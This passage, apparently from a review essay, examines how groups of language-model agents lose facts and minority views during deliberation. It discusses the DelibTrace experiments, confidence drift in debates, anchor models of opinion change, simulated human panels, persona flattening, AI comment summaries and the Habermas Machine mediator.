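3. It sorts the facts into four overlapping sets. Each agent receives one set and an assigned answer, yes or no, and writes a post that mentions all its facts.
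4. For three rounds, the agents read one another's posts and rewrite their own. After each round, GPT-5 lists the facts that each post still contains and classifies the post as a yes or a no.

The critical label is only roughly reliable. When people picked the critical fact from a pair, they matched GPT-5's label about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Wan and colleagues measure retention with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items two sets share by the number that appear in either:

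J(X, Y) = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|

*System retention* compares all the facts the agents received with all the facts that at least one post still contains. *Agent retention* compares each agent's own facts with those in its own post, then averages the scores. *Stance entropy* measures how evenly the answers are spread, where p is the share of agents answering yes:

H = −p ln(p) − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

Suppose an issue has five critical facts. Agent A starts with facts 1, 2 and 3, B with 3 and 4, and C with 4 and 5. In the last round, A mentions 1 and 3, B mentions 1, 3 and 4, and C mentions only 3. At least one agent still mentions each of facts 1, 3 and 4, so system retention is 3/5, or 0.6. A, B and C score 2/3, 2/3 and 0, an average of 0.44. If one agent starts with yes and two with no, and all three finish with no, entropy falls from 0.64 to 0.

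B lost nothing in this example, but its score fell to 2/3 because it learned a fact from A. Agent retention counts learning from others as a loss, so system retention is the better measure.

### How many facts survive

Wan and colleagues ran DelibTrace on 710 ethics cases from the forum, chosen because people had disagreed about them, and 1,044 public issues from news articles. Before the discussion, the agents' posts contained nearly all the critical facts. The table shows the share of these facts that at least one agent still mentioned after three rounds, both when every agent read all the others' posts and when the agents were connected in a branching tree.

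| Model | Ethics, all connected | Ethics, tree | News, all connected | News, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46.5% | 35.3% | 32.2% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 76.7% | 77.4% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 78.3% | 77.2% | 71.5% | 70.2% |

GPT-4.1 lost up to about 72% of the critical facts, while Qwen and Gemini lost between 22% and 38%. Part of the difference may be that GPT-4.1 writes less, which leaves less room for facts. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 averaged 87 words, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146. All three models are behind the best models of late 2026, so these percentages may not apply to newer models.

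Agents lose some facts when they rewrite their own posts, but they lose many more in discussion. GPT-4.1 agents that revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19 percentage points of the critical facts on news issues, compared with 68 points in a discussion. This is probably because each agent had to write a single paragraph, so replies to other agents took up space that its own facts had filled. The facts that survived tended to be more general than those that disappeared.

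Prompting agents to be stubborn preserved much more disagreement, as measured by stance entropy, but hardly changed how many facts they retained. Mixing models improved fact retention only relative to the worst model. A group of GPT-4.1, Gemini and Qwen agents kept 59.8% of the critical facts on news issues, close to the average for the three models run separately.

Lost facts might also make it harder for a group to reject a false claim. Wan and colleagues gave one agent a false story about a news issue and put it in a group of GPT-4.1 agents. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs, although GPT-4.1 recognised every false story when it had the full article. They report that retention of critical facts fell from 46.5% without the false story to 19.3% with it. But 46.5% matches their result for ethics cases, and their figure for news is 32.2%, so the false story probably reduced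 retention less than they suggest.

### Whether unmentioned facts are really lost

Low retention probably means that agents lost facts, not just that they avoided repeating themselves as people do in conversation. The prompt told agents to keep their known facts and the details of the event as far as possible. It gave them only their own previous post and the other agents' posts, without the original list, so once a fact had dropped out of all the posts, no agent could read it again.

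The loss is real, but it is tied to a particular design. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that keeping the whole discussion in every agent's input raised accuracy on one dataset from 78.8% to 83.6%. Letting agents look facts up again may help more. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that require combining several documents.

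Wan and colleagues also tested whether the loss matters for understanding an issue. They showed GPT-5 the full set of facts and the surviving ones, and asked whether someone who had only the surviving facts would be seriously misled. The share judged misleading rose from 31.0% after the first round to 64.5% after the third on ethics cases, and from 33.9% to 58.4% on news issues. For the facts that every agent mentioned, the share was around 90% or more, but it barely changed between rounds, so it probably reflects how few facts all the agents shared to begin with.

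Wan and colleagues tested final judgments on forum cases where people almost all agreed and a single model judged correctly from the full description. In 19.2% of these cases, the majority of the agents reached the wrong judgment. The researchers attribute this to lost facts, but the agents had also started with partial information and assigned answers, and the assigned answers may have caused some of the errors. Repeating the test with every fact kept in view would show how much of the 19.2% comes from lost facts.

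The majority's final answer also matched the answer the model gave directly, without discussion, in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, the type of issue and the layout. Wan and colleagues conclude that discussion pulls agents back towards the model's prior, the answer it already favours. This is plausible, but the model had the full background when it answered directly, so some matches may have occurred because the facts favoured one answer and both procedures led to it.

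### Why probabilities can't replace facts

Agents sometimes need to share facts, even though sharing only their estimates of how likely an answer is would take less space. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, explain when estimates aren't enough. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, another knows which type the shop delivered, and they want to work out whether the two match. If both types are equally common, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%. Exchanging these estimates doesn't help, but the agents can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

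In a test built on examples like this, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, and passing on the facts gave it in all 60. The agents' probabilities were exactly right, so better judgment by each agent would not have helped. But when three agents each had a separate sensor reading of the same machine, a formula that combined their probabilities without counting shared information twice gave the correct combined probability every time.

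The result matters for any group whose members each hold different parts of the relevant information, as in a hidden profile. Two agents that both report 50% may have no useful evidence, or they may each have evidence that would be conclusive if combined.

### Three measures of doubt

Researchers can measure an agent's doubt in three ways, which often give different results. The first is the probability the model gives to each possible answer, which researchers read from its output before it picks a word. The second is *stated confidence*, a number the model writes when asked how sure it is. The third is its hedging, in words such as "probably" or "I lean towards". A model might give Madrid a probability of 60%, state a confidence of 90% and write "the answer is Madrid" with no hedge.

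Agents normally see only each other's words and any confidence number stated with them. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* notes that models tend to overstate their confidence, and that nothing ensures that other agents will weigh that confidence appropriately. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) also found distortion when agents put numerical beliefs into words. GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, Claude exaggerated mainly negative ones, and Llama shifted everything downwards. Agents in a group that mixes these models could misread how strongly they disagree.

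### Confidence when another agent disagrees

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used the first measure. They asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictional second model with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. The advice agreed, disagreed or was blank. The model could see its first answer in only some trials. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model.

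Probability theory says how far confidence should move. If a model is 80% sure and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

It should therefore keep its answer. But when its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence fell 2.58 times as far as it should have in response to disagreement. In this example, that would leave it only about 37% sure, so it would switch. Gemma gave roughly the right weight to advice that agreed with it. Even when told that the adviser was no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its initial confidence was below about 77%.

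Seeing its own answer had the opposite effect. It raised the model's confidence by about 21 points when the advice was blank and so added no information. Facing disagreement, the model changed its mind in 39.2% of trials when it could see its answer and 85.0% when it could not. This resistance disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model, so the model was favouring its own answer rather than any answer it could see. Three of Ni and Zou's four models also yielded less when they could see their first answer, but Hu and Qu's models abandoned most of their correct answers even when they could see them.

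When models debate assigned sides, confidence can rise on both sides at once. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, held 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three speeches, both models privately stated their chance of winning. Since only one side can win, these estimates should average about 50%. Instead, the average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% at the end, and in 61.7% of debates both sides finished at 75% or more.

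Models also grew more confident of winning when they debated copies of themselves. Telling them they had exactly a 50% chance of winning lowered their average opening confidence to 50%, but it still climbed to 57.1%. Prompting them to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise more, to about 3 points.

These numbers are about winning, so they don't show that the models became surer that their side was right. The two studies also measured confidence differently. Kumaran and colleagues read the probabilities, while Prasad and Nguyen asked the models for a number. Still, the debaters could see their own speeches. This may partly explain why they grew more confident, as Gemma did when it saw its own answer, though neither study tested this.

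### Averaging and the hidden anchor

Mathematical models of opinion offer another way to study how confidence moves. The simplest, the DeGroot rule, has each agent move part of the way towards the others. For an agent that reads one neighbour:

new opinion = own + ε × (neighbour − own)

Here ε is the size of the step. Repeated averaging usually brings the whole group to one shared opinion. The Friedkin-Johnsen rule adds stubbornness by pulling each agent back towards its first opinion, which can leave a lasting disagreement:

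new opinion = λ × (DeGroot result) + (1 − λ) × own first opinion

Both rules only take averages, so no agent can end up outside the range of opinions the group started with. If three agents put the chance of a diagnosis between 50% and 60%, neither rule can produce 70%.

Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found discussions that broke this limit. Three copies of a model diagnosed a disease from a list of symptoms, each reading one other copy's answer over five rounds. In one case, Llama-3.1-70B agents' stated probability for the right diagnosis, COVID, climbed from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's starting value. Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden *anchor*, an opinion that the agent never states but that keeps pulling on it:

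new opinion = own + α × (neighbour − own) + β × (anchor − own)

Suppose an agent starts at 0.60, its neighbour is at 0.50, and ε and α are both 0.3. The DeGroot rule moves the agent down to 0.57. With λ at 0.8, the Friedkin-Johnsen rule moves it to about 0.58. With β at 0.34 and an anchor at 0.95, the third rule moves it up to 0.69.

Any rule with extra adjustable numbers will fit past data better, so Pokharel and Dantu fitted the rules to two runs of each case and used them to predict a third run. For Llama, the anchor rule explained 44% of the variation in how opinions changed from round to round, and the averaging rules explained about 5%. All three rules predicted poorly for Qwen3-32B, and for gpt-oss-20b the anchor rule did worse than guessing the average change. The evidence for an anchor outside the starting range therefore rests on one model and ten medical cases. Pokharel and Dantu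 also inferred the anchor from the answers and didn't look for it inside the model.

Another explanation is that agents treat agreement as new evidence. If two agents start at even odds and independent evidence moves each to 60%, their combined evidence supports about 69%, which is higher than any average of their estimates. Copies of one model reading the same symptoms don't have independent evidence, but they may act as if they do. Pokharel and Dantu did not compare this explanation with the anchor. Under either explanation, climbing confidence is a poor sign of accuracy. Llama's groups showed the largest climbs but ended on the right diagnosis in only 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two models.

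*Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (Probine, Bayiz and colleagues, 2026) simulated discussions of contested topics among Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents. Predictions of the group's average opinion had up to 88% less error when they included a pull towards an opinion that depends on the model and the topic. This is separate support for something like an anchor, and it fits the tendency in DelibTrace for groups to return to the model's direct answer.

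By contrast, *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026) argues that the Friedkin-Johnsen rule does describe deliberation among language models, so the outcome is a weighted mix of the agents' initial beliefs. This may be true of gpt-oss-20b, whose inferred anchors lay close to its first opinions. If the outcome is such a mix, adding agents with a minority view will shift it, but if the model's anchor dominates, the group may drift back to the same conclusion whatever views its members start with.

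### Whether doubt reaches the conclusion

On questions with right answers, stated confidence usually stays high or rises during discussion, even when the group is wrong. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an extreme case in which agents running Ministral, a small model, debated hard arithmetic problems and stated an average confidence of 98.1% but were right 14.4% of the time. Debate also made confidence a worse guide to correctness than revising alone did. After debating a set of hard exam questions, Qwen agents were only 1.4 points more confident when right than when wrong, compared with 4.2 points after revising alone. In more than half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, every agent stated the same confidence, so weighting votes by confidence would have changed nothing.

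*More Debate, Same Evidence* found that agents' confidence in the second round correlated strongly with their confidence in the first (0.69) but hardly at all with whether they were right (0.10). Answers stated with at least 90% confidence were right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than answers stated with 60% to 70% confidence.

Uncertainty can also get lost when one agent passes its result to the next. A research agent might find weak evidence that a supplier is reliable and pass on only "the supplier is reliable". *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such hand-offs hide earlier uncertainty. *LProp* (2026) warns that later steps may then treat a tentative judgment as a reliable premise and not check it.

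Groups therefore tend to turn remaining doubt into a confident conclusion, at least when they answer factual questions and report their confidence as a number. There is much less evidence on written conclusions about contested issues. DelibTrace allowed agents to express uncertainty, and in the passport case one agent wrote that the others' arguments had made it "a little less certain". But the scoring recorded only yes or no, so a group of hesitant agents that all leaned the same way would have a stance entropy of zero, the same as a group that agreed with certainty. Wan and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, keeping a shared record of facts and caveats outside the posts, so that the final conclusion could draw on more than the last round of posts.

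## Whether simulated groups disagree the way people do

A simulation of people should drop dissent exactly as often as people do. Researchers and planners use such simulations because real discussions are expensive. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that testing each new scenario means recruiting and coordinating enough groups for a comparison. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2025) describes models acting as poll respondents, as focus groups and as "proxy citizens" that represent people's preferences in civic processes.

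A simulation can start with the right individual opinions and still misrepresent how much the group disagrees after discussion. Suppose four residents rate a road closure 1, 3, 4 and 6 on a six-point scale, and four agents start with the same ratings. After a discussion, the residents' ratings are unchanged, but the agents give 3, 3, 4 and 4. The average is still 3.5 in both groups, but the simulation no longer includes the strongest opposition or the strongest support.

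### Replaying 100 human discussions

Shao tested simulated groups on the Wason card task. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show, for example, E, K, 4 and 7. The group must decide which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its other side. The answer is E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. Turning over the 4 is a common mistake. The share of participants with the right answer rose from 11% before their discussion to 33% afterwards.

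Shao used 400 of 500 recorded text-chat discussions to adjust the simulation and kept the other 100 for a test planned in advance. Each participant's agent was given that person's first answer and told to defend it. Without assigned answers, the models would have solved the puzzle far more often than people do. The agents could speak or pass, and they never saw the right answer or the human discussion. The main tests used one DeepSeek model in both an ordinary chat mode and a mode that reasons before answering.

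How often the human groups reached full consensus depends on the scoring rule.

| Whose answers must match | Human groups counted | Full consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Every member's last recorded choice | 100 | 24.0% |
| Every answer that members submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Every member who posted a message | 100 | 57.0% |
| Every member, in groups where all of them posted | 45 | 51.1% |

About a fifth of the people never posted, and the record kept their last selection. If three members settle on E and 7 while a silent fourth is still recorded as choosing E and 4, the group is unanimous only if members who never posted are excluded.

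Agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison is with the 45 groups in which every person posted. In those groups, people reached full consensus 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for chat agents and 95.6% for reasoning agents. Shao chose this comparison after seeing the results, and the 45 groups were smaller than average. But comparing the agents with the answers people submitted, across 98 groups, gave almost the same gaps, 34.0 percentage points for chat agents and 43.9 for reasoning agents.

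The Wason task is famous, and the models may have remembered its answer, so Shao replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle and kept the logic the same. Reasoning agents still reached full consensus in 98.7% of groups, but 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12.0% with ordinary cards. Among chat agents, 43.3% of groups agreed on a wrong answer and 36.7% on the right one. The reworded rule is less natural, and the meanings of the words may have drawn agents to the same cards. Even so, the two versions would have led to very different predictions of how often people agree on a mistake.

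Shao also hid the agents' messages from one another in the ordinary version. Full consensus among chat agents fell from 87.0% to 31.0%, so most of their agreement depended on seeing each other's messages. Reasoning agents still agreed in 91.0% of groups, always on the right answer, which suggests that they had dropped their assigned answers and solved the puzzle separately. In the main test, only 17.1% of reasoning agents kept their assigned answer throughout.

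These results come mainly from one model and one puzzle. Qwen3-14B, an open model from another developer, reached full consensus in 65.7% of the 100 groups. Shao compares this with the human figure of 24.0%, but the gap would be much smaller with the figures of 51% to 57%.

### Discussions of opinion

In a small supplementary study, by contrast, simulated agents converged less than people did. Shao simulated classroom discussions that 20 students, in five groups, had held about AI-assisted hiring. Students who had looked for jobs and students who hadn't began with different opinions, and reading and discussion closed about 77% of the gap between their average ratings. In two versions of the simulation, the agents closed only about a third as much of the gap as the students did. In a third version, which reminded agents of their opinion on every turn, they closed 64% as much.

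Twenty students and a single run of each version are weak evidence, but a much larger study found that simulated groups also agree too much on matters of opinion. *DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) recorded 2,788 people in 697 groups of four, each assigned one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Members privately rated their agreement from 1 to 6, chatted with each of the other three in turn and then privately rated it again. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each participant from demographic details, the first rating and the reasons for it, and had the twins hold the same conversations.

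They measured how much the standard deviation of private ratings within a group fell during the discussion. They also trained the models on some of the human discussions and tested them on the rest. The table shows the average fall in standard deviation before and after this training.

| | New groups, familiar topics | New groups, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.34, then 0.06 | 0.47, then 0.12 |
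| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.58, then 0.08 | 0.67, then 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48, then 0.22 | 0.62, then 0.20 |

Before training, the twins' ratings converged several times as much as people's, partly because the twins moved too readily towards a partner's view. One participant began by firmly disagreeing that news organisations report well on government leaders, and still called the organisations very biased in the last round. That participant's untrained twin announced "a change of heart" and ended in full agreement with the statement, while the trained twin ended with the participant's initial view.

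Training on human discussions removed most of the excess, though for Qwen it removed less on new topics. Training was much less successful at getting the twins to predict individuals, and the trained twins still missed a person's final rating by 1.0 to 1.3 points on average. All three models are small, so larger ones may behave differently.

Discussion may also have little to do with why simulated agents change their opinions. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested six models, partly with agents based on real respondents to South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors. These agents reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor the way those opinions changed. In controlled experiments, agents changed position by similar amounts even when they couldn't see one another's contributions, and they moved far less when they only restated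 their starting positions. If simulated residents become more supportive of a proposal, a planner therefore can't assume that the arguments persuaded them.

### How simulated people misrepresent identity groups

The digital twins began with a real person's opinion, but often a planner has no such record and just tells the model to answer as, say, a woman or a person with impaired vision. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this approach with 16 identities, 3,200 human participants and four models from 2023, including GPT-4. It used free-text answers, unlike most opinion surveys of single models.

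For each identity, the researchers collected answers from people who held it and from outsiders imitating them, then used six measures to check which set the models' answers resembled more. When asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society, the models gave answers closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote about being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. Such errors were much rarer in narrow tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive.

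Wang and colleagues explain that online text seldom includes its author's identity. When a text mentions blindness, the author may well be a sighted person writing about blind people, so the model learns what others say about the group. Replacing labels with names, such as "Darnell Pierre" for a Black man, usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to those of real members of those groups.

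The models also *flattened* groups, meaning that their answers varied less than real members' answers. This held for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted each set of 100 answers into five categories, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. The models often described being non-binary as a uniform struggle to have one's pronouns respected, while one real participant used both "he" and "they" and called the matter "a bit complicated". Raising the temperature setting did not fix this, because GPT-4's text became incoherent before it became as varied in meaning as people's.

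Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening of views to text prediction, but training on text prediction tends to preserve rare views, and much of the flattening comes from later training. Their explanation of why models sound like outsiders is more convincing, and it would apply to any model trained on text that doesn't identify who wrote it.

Some evidence comes from later models, though these are also out of date. *A Tale of Two Identities*, by Venkit, Li and colleagues, audited personas written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5. According to Penn State, the study compared more than 1,500 personas with real people of similar backgrounds and found that the models overemphasised racial markers and flattened complex identities.

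Flattening removes dissent before a discussion starts. If every simulated older patient objects to the kidney rule for the same reason, the panel won't hear from an older patient who supports it or one who objects for an unusual reason.

### Mixing models to preserve disagreement

Planners can also assign each agent a value instead of an identity. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) ran 120 simulated policy deliberations. In each one, three agents debated three options, then seven evaluators read the debate and ranked the options according to an assigned value, such as security, pragmatism or simplicity. If the evaluators choose the same option regardless of their values, Sela calls the result *artificial consensus*.

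In the baseline, every agent ran on Mistral-7B. In the mixed version, each evaluator ran on a different model with 7 to 9 billion parameters. *First-choice concentration* measures how far the evaluators' top choices cluster on one option. If the leading option gets v of the seven votes, the reported values correspond to:

concentration = (v − 7/3) / (7 − 7/3)

Unanimity scores 100%, five votes score 57.1%, and a three-two-two split, the most even one possible, scores 14.3%.

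One scenario was about how child welfare services should balance keeping families together with protecting children. Mixing models cut concentration from 70.9% to 46.1%, which means the leading option's average vote fell from about 5.6 to 4.5. Intensive family support, which offered the most resources, still won 32 of 35 runs. The other scenario, on unaffordable housing, had no dominant option, and concentration fell from 46.0% to 22.9%. Public housing won 23 of 25 runs with the single model. With mixed models, rent control won 15 of 35, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with 5 ties.

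Sela then added a coherence check, in which Claude Sonnet 4 scored how well each evaluator's reasons followed from its assigned value, without seeing how the evaluator voted. Evaluators with low scores counted for less. This lowered concentration in the child welfare scenario from 46.1% to 40.8%, because several low-scoring evaluators had sided with the majority. It raised concentration in the housing scenario from 22.9% to 26.6%, because the two values with the highest scores, performance and risk tolerance, usually led to deregulation, and the check strengthened that side. Weighting votes by the quality of their reasoning can therefore reduce a viewpoint's influence just because a weaker model is arguing for it. Sela recommends reporting the results with and without the weights.

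Some of the added disagreement probably comes from the models rather than the values. Three evaluators had the same value, security, but still behaved quite differently. By Sela's count, both evaluators reasoned faithfully from their values in only about half of the expected conflicts between values. The baseline also used only one model, and another might have been less uniform. Above all, Sela had no human groups for comparison, so the study shows how to get more disagreement from a simulation but can't show how much would be realistic.

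### When a simulated group can inform a decision

Simulated groups reproduce some features of human ones. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), groups of three models from different companies discussed numerical estimates. Discussion improved the estimates, and the models kept the improvement when they later answered individually, as people had in an earlier study.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simulations can predict the effect of changing a scenario. They repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o agents, using both groups of equals and groups in which advisers reported to a leader. In one experiment, describing the outcomes of an epidemic as lives lost instead of lives saved made both people and agents choose riskier policies. In five of the six group comparisons, changing the scenario shifted people's and agents' answers in the same direction. But in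 two of the three experiments, the agents' final answers varied less than people's.

The simulation also failed to show who would respond most. In 108 checks on individual participants, it never correctly identified a characteristic, such as age or ideology, that changed a person's response. Zhu and colleagues also tried to correct human samples that overrepresented some groups by using simulated answers. The correction reduced the error in 40.7% of trials but increased it on average.

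The evidence therefore supports using simulated groups to choose which wordings or procedures to test on people, and to collect arguments that a consultation might otherwise miss. It doesn't support using them to estimate how many people would agree after a discussion or whether a minority would continue to disagree. Before relying on a simulation for those estimates, a planner would need to show that it matches real groups discussing similar questions. The comparison would have to use groups that weren't used to build the simulation, and score people and agents in the same way. A hospital board reviewing the kidney rule could use a simulated panel to draft a list of possible objections. It would still have to ask older patients which objections they share, what is missing from the list and whether they could accept the rule.

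## How AI summaries and mediators treat minority views

Even when the opinions come from real people, a model's summary can leave some views out. An official who receives a one-page summary of 1,000 comments is unlikely to read them all to find out what is missing.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured this loss with a dataset called DeliberationBank. For each of ten questions, 300 people in the United States wrote an opinion. Five questions, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, had two clear sides. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed the writer's life. Five models then summarised the opinions in batches of different sizes. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one question and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on how well it reflected their view, how informative it was, how neutral it was, and whether they would approve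 of policymakers using it.

The researchers wanted to test 18 models, which would have required far more ratings than people could give. Ordinary language models were poor substitutes for human raters. When they rated the same summaries from the same people's perspectives, the correlation with the human ratings never exceeded 0.4 on any of the four points. The researchers therefore trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of the human judgments. On the other 900, its average correlation with the human ratings was about 0.48, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model.

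### Two kinds of minority

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new responses to each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about AI's effect on people's lives. They identified minorities both by asking people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans and by using software to find opinions that were unusual among those with the same stance or topic. The two groups overlapped by less than 10%. For example, the software flagged a comment that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race, but its author didn't feel like a minority. Another person did feel like one after writing only that it was too early to judge the tariffs, which many others had also said.

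DeliberationJudge scored how well each summary reflected each opinion, from 0 to 1. The table shows how much lower minority opinions scored than the rest.

| How the study identified minority opinions | Tariffs | AI's effect on people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| The writer felt that most Americans disagreed | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Software found the opinion unusual | 0.03 | 0.04 |

A shortfall of 0.08 equals about 0.6 points on the five-point scale people used, and 0.03 about a quarter of a point. Across all ten original questions, unusual opinions scored 0.036 lower on average, compared with 0.001 for randomly chosen opinions. The average shortfall was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching models would not remove it.

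Some of the shortfall may come from DeliberationJudge, since nobody asked the writers whether the summaries reflected their views. The judge has little to compare with a summary when a comment is hesitant, and an unusual comment may be unlike anything in its training. The comparison with random opinions rules out an effect of group size, but not an effect of the judge. A low score also doesn't always mean a summary is unfair. One person wrote about using AI to help brew kombucha, and a short summary of 1,000 comments can reasonably leave that out. Leaving out an uncommon reason that would change the decision is much worse, but both omissions are scored the same way.

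The order of the comments made no consistent difference, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. When GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B summarised 500 or 1,000 comments, those near the start scored about as well as those near the end. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, then stopped improving.

### How the Habermas Machine writes a group statement

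People whose views a summary leaves out usually have no chance to object before it reaches the officials. An AI mediator gives them one by showing the group a draft and revising it after criticism. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested such a system, the Habermas Machine, with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from reasoned discussion among equals. Groups of about five considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure took about 15 minutes per question:

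1. Each participant privately writes an opinion, which averaged 65 words in the experiments.
2. A language model writes 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 candidates.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings with a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
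5. The participants rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The smaller model is a reward model like those used in preference training, but it predicts separately for each person, so disagreement remains until the vote. In a later paper (2026), Tessler and colleagues report that the predicted rankings and the vote did more to win people's endorsement than any other part of the system.

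They also warn that the predictions may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or have trouble expressing their views. Every participant has an equal vote in step 4, but if the model predicts someone's opinion incorrectly, that person's vote goes to the wrong statement. The participant can correct this in step 5 only if a better statement is among the few that remain.

### What the voting rule does to a minority

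The Schulze method compares the statements in pairs. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. If three statements beat one another in a circle, the method ignores the narrowest of the three victories.

Suppose five people are considering three statements about the kidney rule. Statement A gives priority to patients who would gain the most years of life, B treats all ages alike, and C counts expected years but limits their weight. Three people rank the statements A, C, B, and two rank them B, C, A. A rule that protects the worst-off scores each statement by the lowest rank anyone gives it. This rule picks C, because everyone ranks C second, while A and B are each somebody's last choice. The table shows the result of the ranked vote, and what changes if one of the three people who ranked A first moves C to the top.

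| | Original rankings | One of the three puts C first |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A wins 3–2 | A wins 3–2 |
| A against C | A wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| C against B | C wins 3–2 | C wins 3–2 |
| Ranked vote picks | A | C |
| Worst-off rule picks | C | C |

Under the ranked vote, the two dissenters can get the compromise only if someone in the majority prefers it. Any other protection must come from the critiques and from the text of the candidates, which may already include compromises. But Tessler and colleagues say the machine has no special mechanism to make its candidates diverse, beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

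The ranked vote does prevent vote-splitting among similar candidates, which matters because sixteen candidates from the same model will often include near-copies. If the group counted only first choices, and the three supporters of A split their votes among three versions of it, B would win with two votes. Under the Schulze method, each version of A still beats B by 3 to 2.

Bakker and colleagues tried a worst-off rule in a 2022 predecessor of the machine. The rule used predicted scores instead of rankings and considered only the score of the participant who disagreed most. The 2026 paper points out that using such scores requires assuming that strength of feeling is comparable between people. People could also gain influence by exaggerating how much they dislike a statement.

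Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, describes the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. That description fits one of the rules in the 2022 system better than it fits the 2024 machine, whose ranked vote does not measure how strongly people feel. Another part of the critique applies to both systems, which try to satisfy people's existing preferences without requiring participants to justify them to one another.

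### How much weight minority opinions received

In groups that began with a disagreement, the minority made up 29% of the members on average. Tessler and colleagues measured how far the group statements leaned towards the minority's views. They used software to place each opinion and statement, by meaning, on a scale from "no, I disagree" to "yes, I agree". They then calculated which mix of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position.

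The minority's weight rose from 0.29 in the initial statements, the same as its share of the group, to 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale with the minority's opinions at 0 and the majority's at 1, the typical statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64. Participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. In a separate experiment, everyone wrote critiques but the machine used them for only some of the statements, and participants ranked the statements that used them higher. The improvement therefore came partly from the content of the critiques, not just from the extra time participants spent.

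However, a position on a line doesn't show whether a statement includes the minority's reasons. "We cautiously support a lower voting age" could have the same position as a firmer statement of support that explains why some members think 16-year-olds are too easily influenced. The method also placed people's own opinions only moderately well, with a correlation of 0.64 between an opinion's position and the writer's rating of the issue.

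In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator, with some training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI mediator's statement 56% of the time. When 155 outside raters compared the two sets of statements, they rated the AI's as clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's perspective. Their ratings did not differ reliably on whether the statements included the minority view or summarised the opinions fairly. On this evidence, the AI includes minority views about as well as an amateur mediator does, though the experiment did not test professionals.

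### How opinions moved afterwards

The participants rated their positions before and after the process. Minority positions gained supporters in 20% to 26% of rounds, but majority positions did so more often, in 29% to 32%. In one set of groups, the share of groups whose members all took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups that read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator did not converge.

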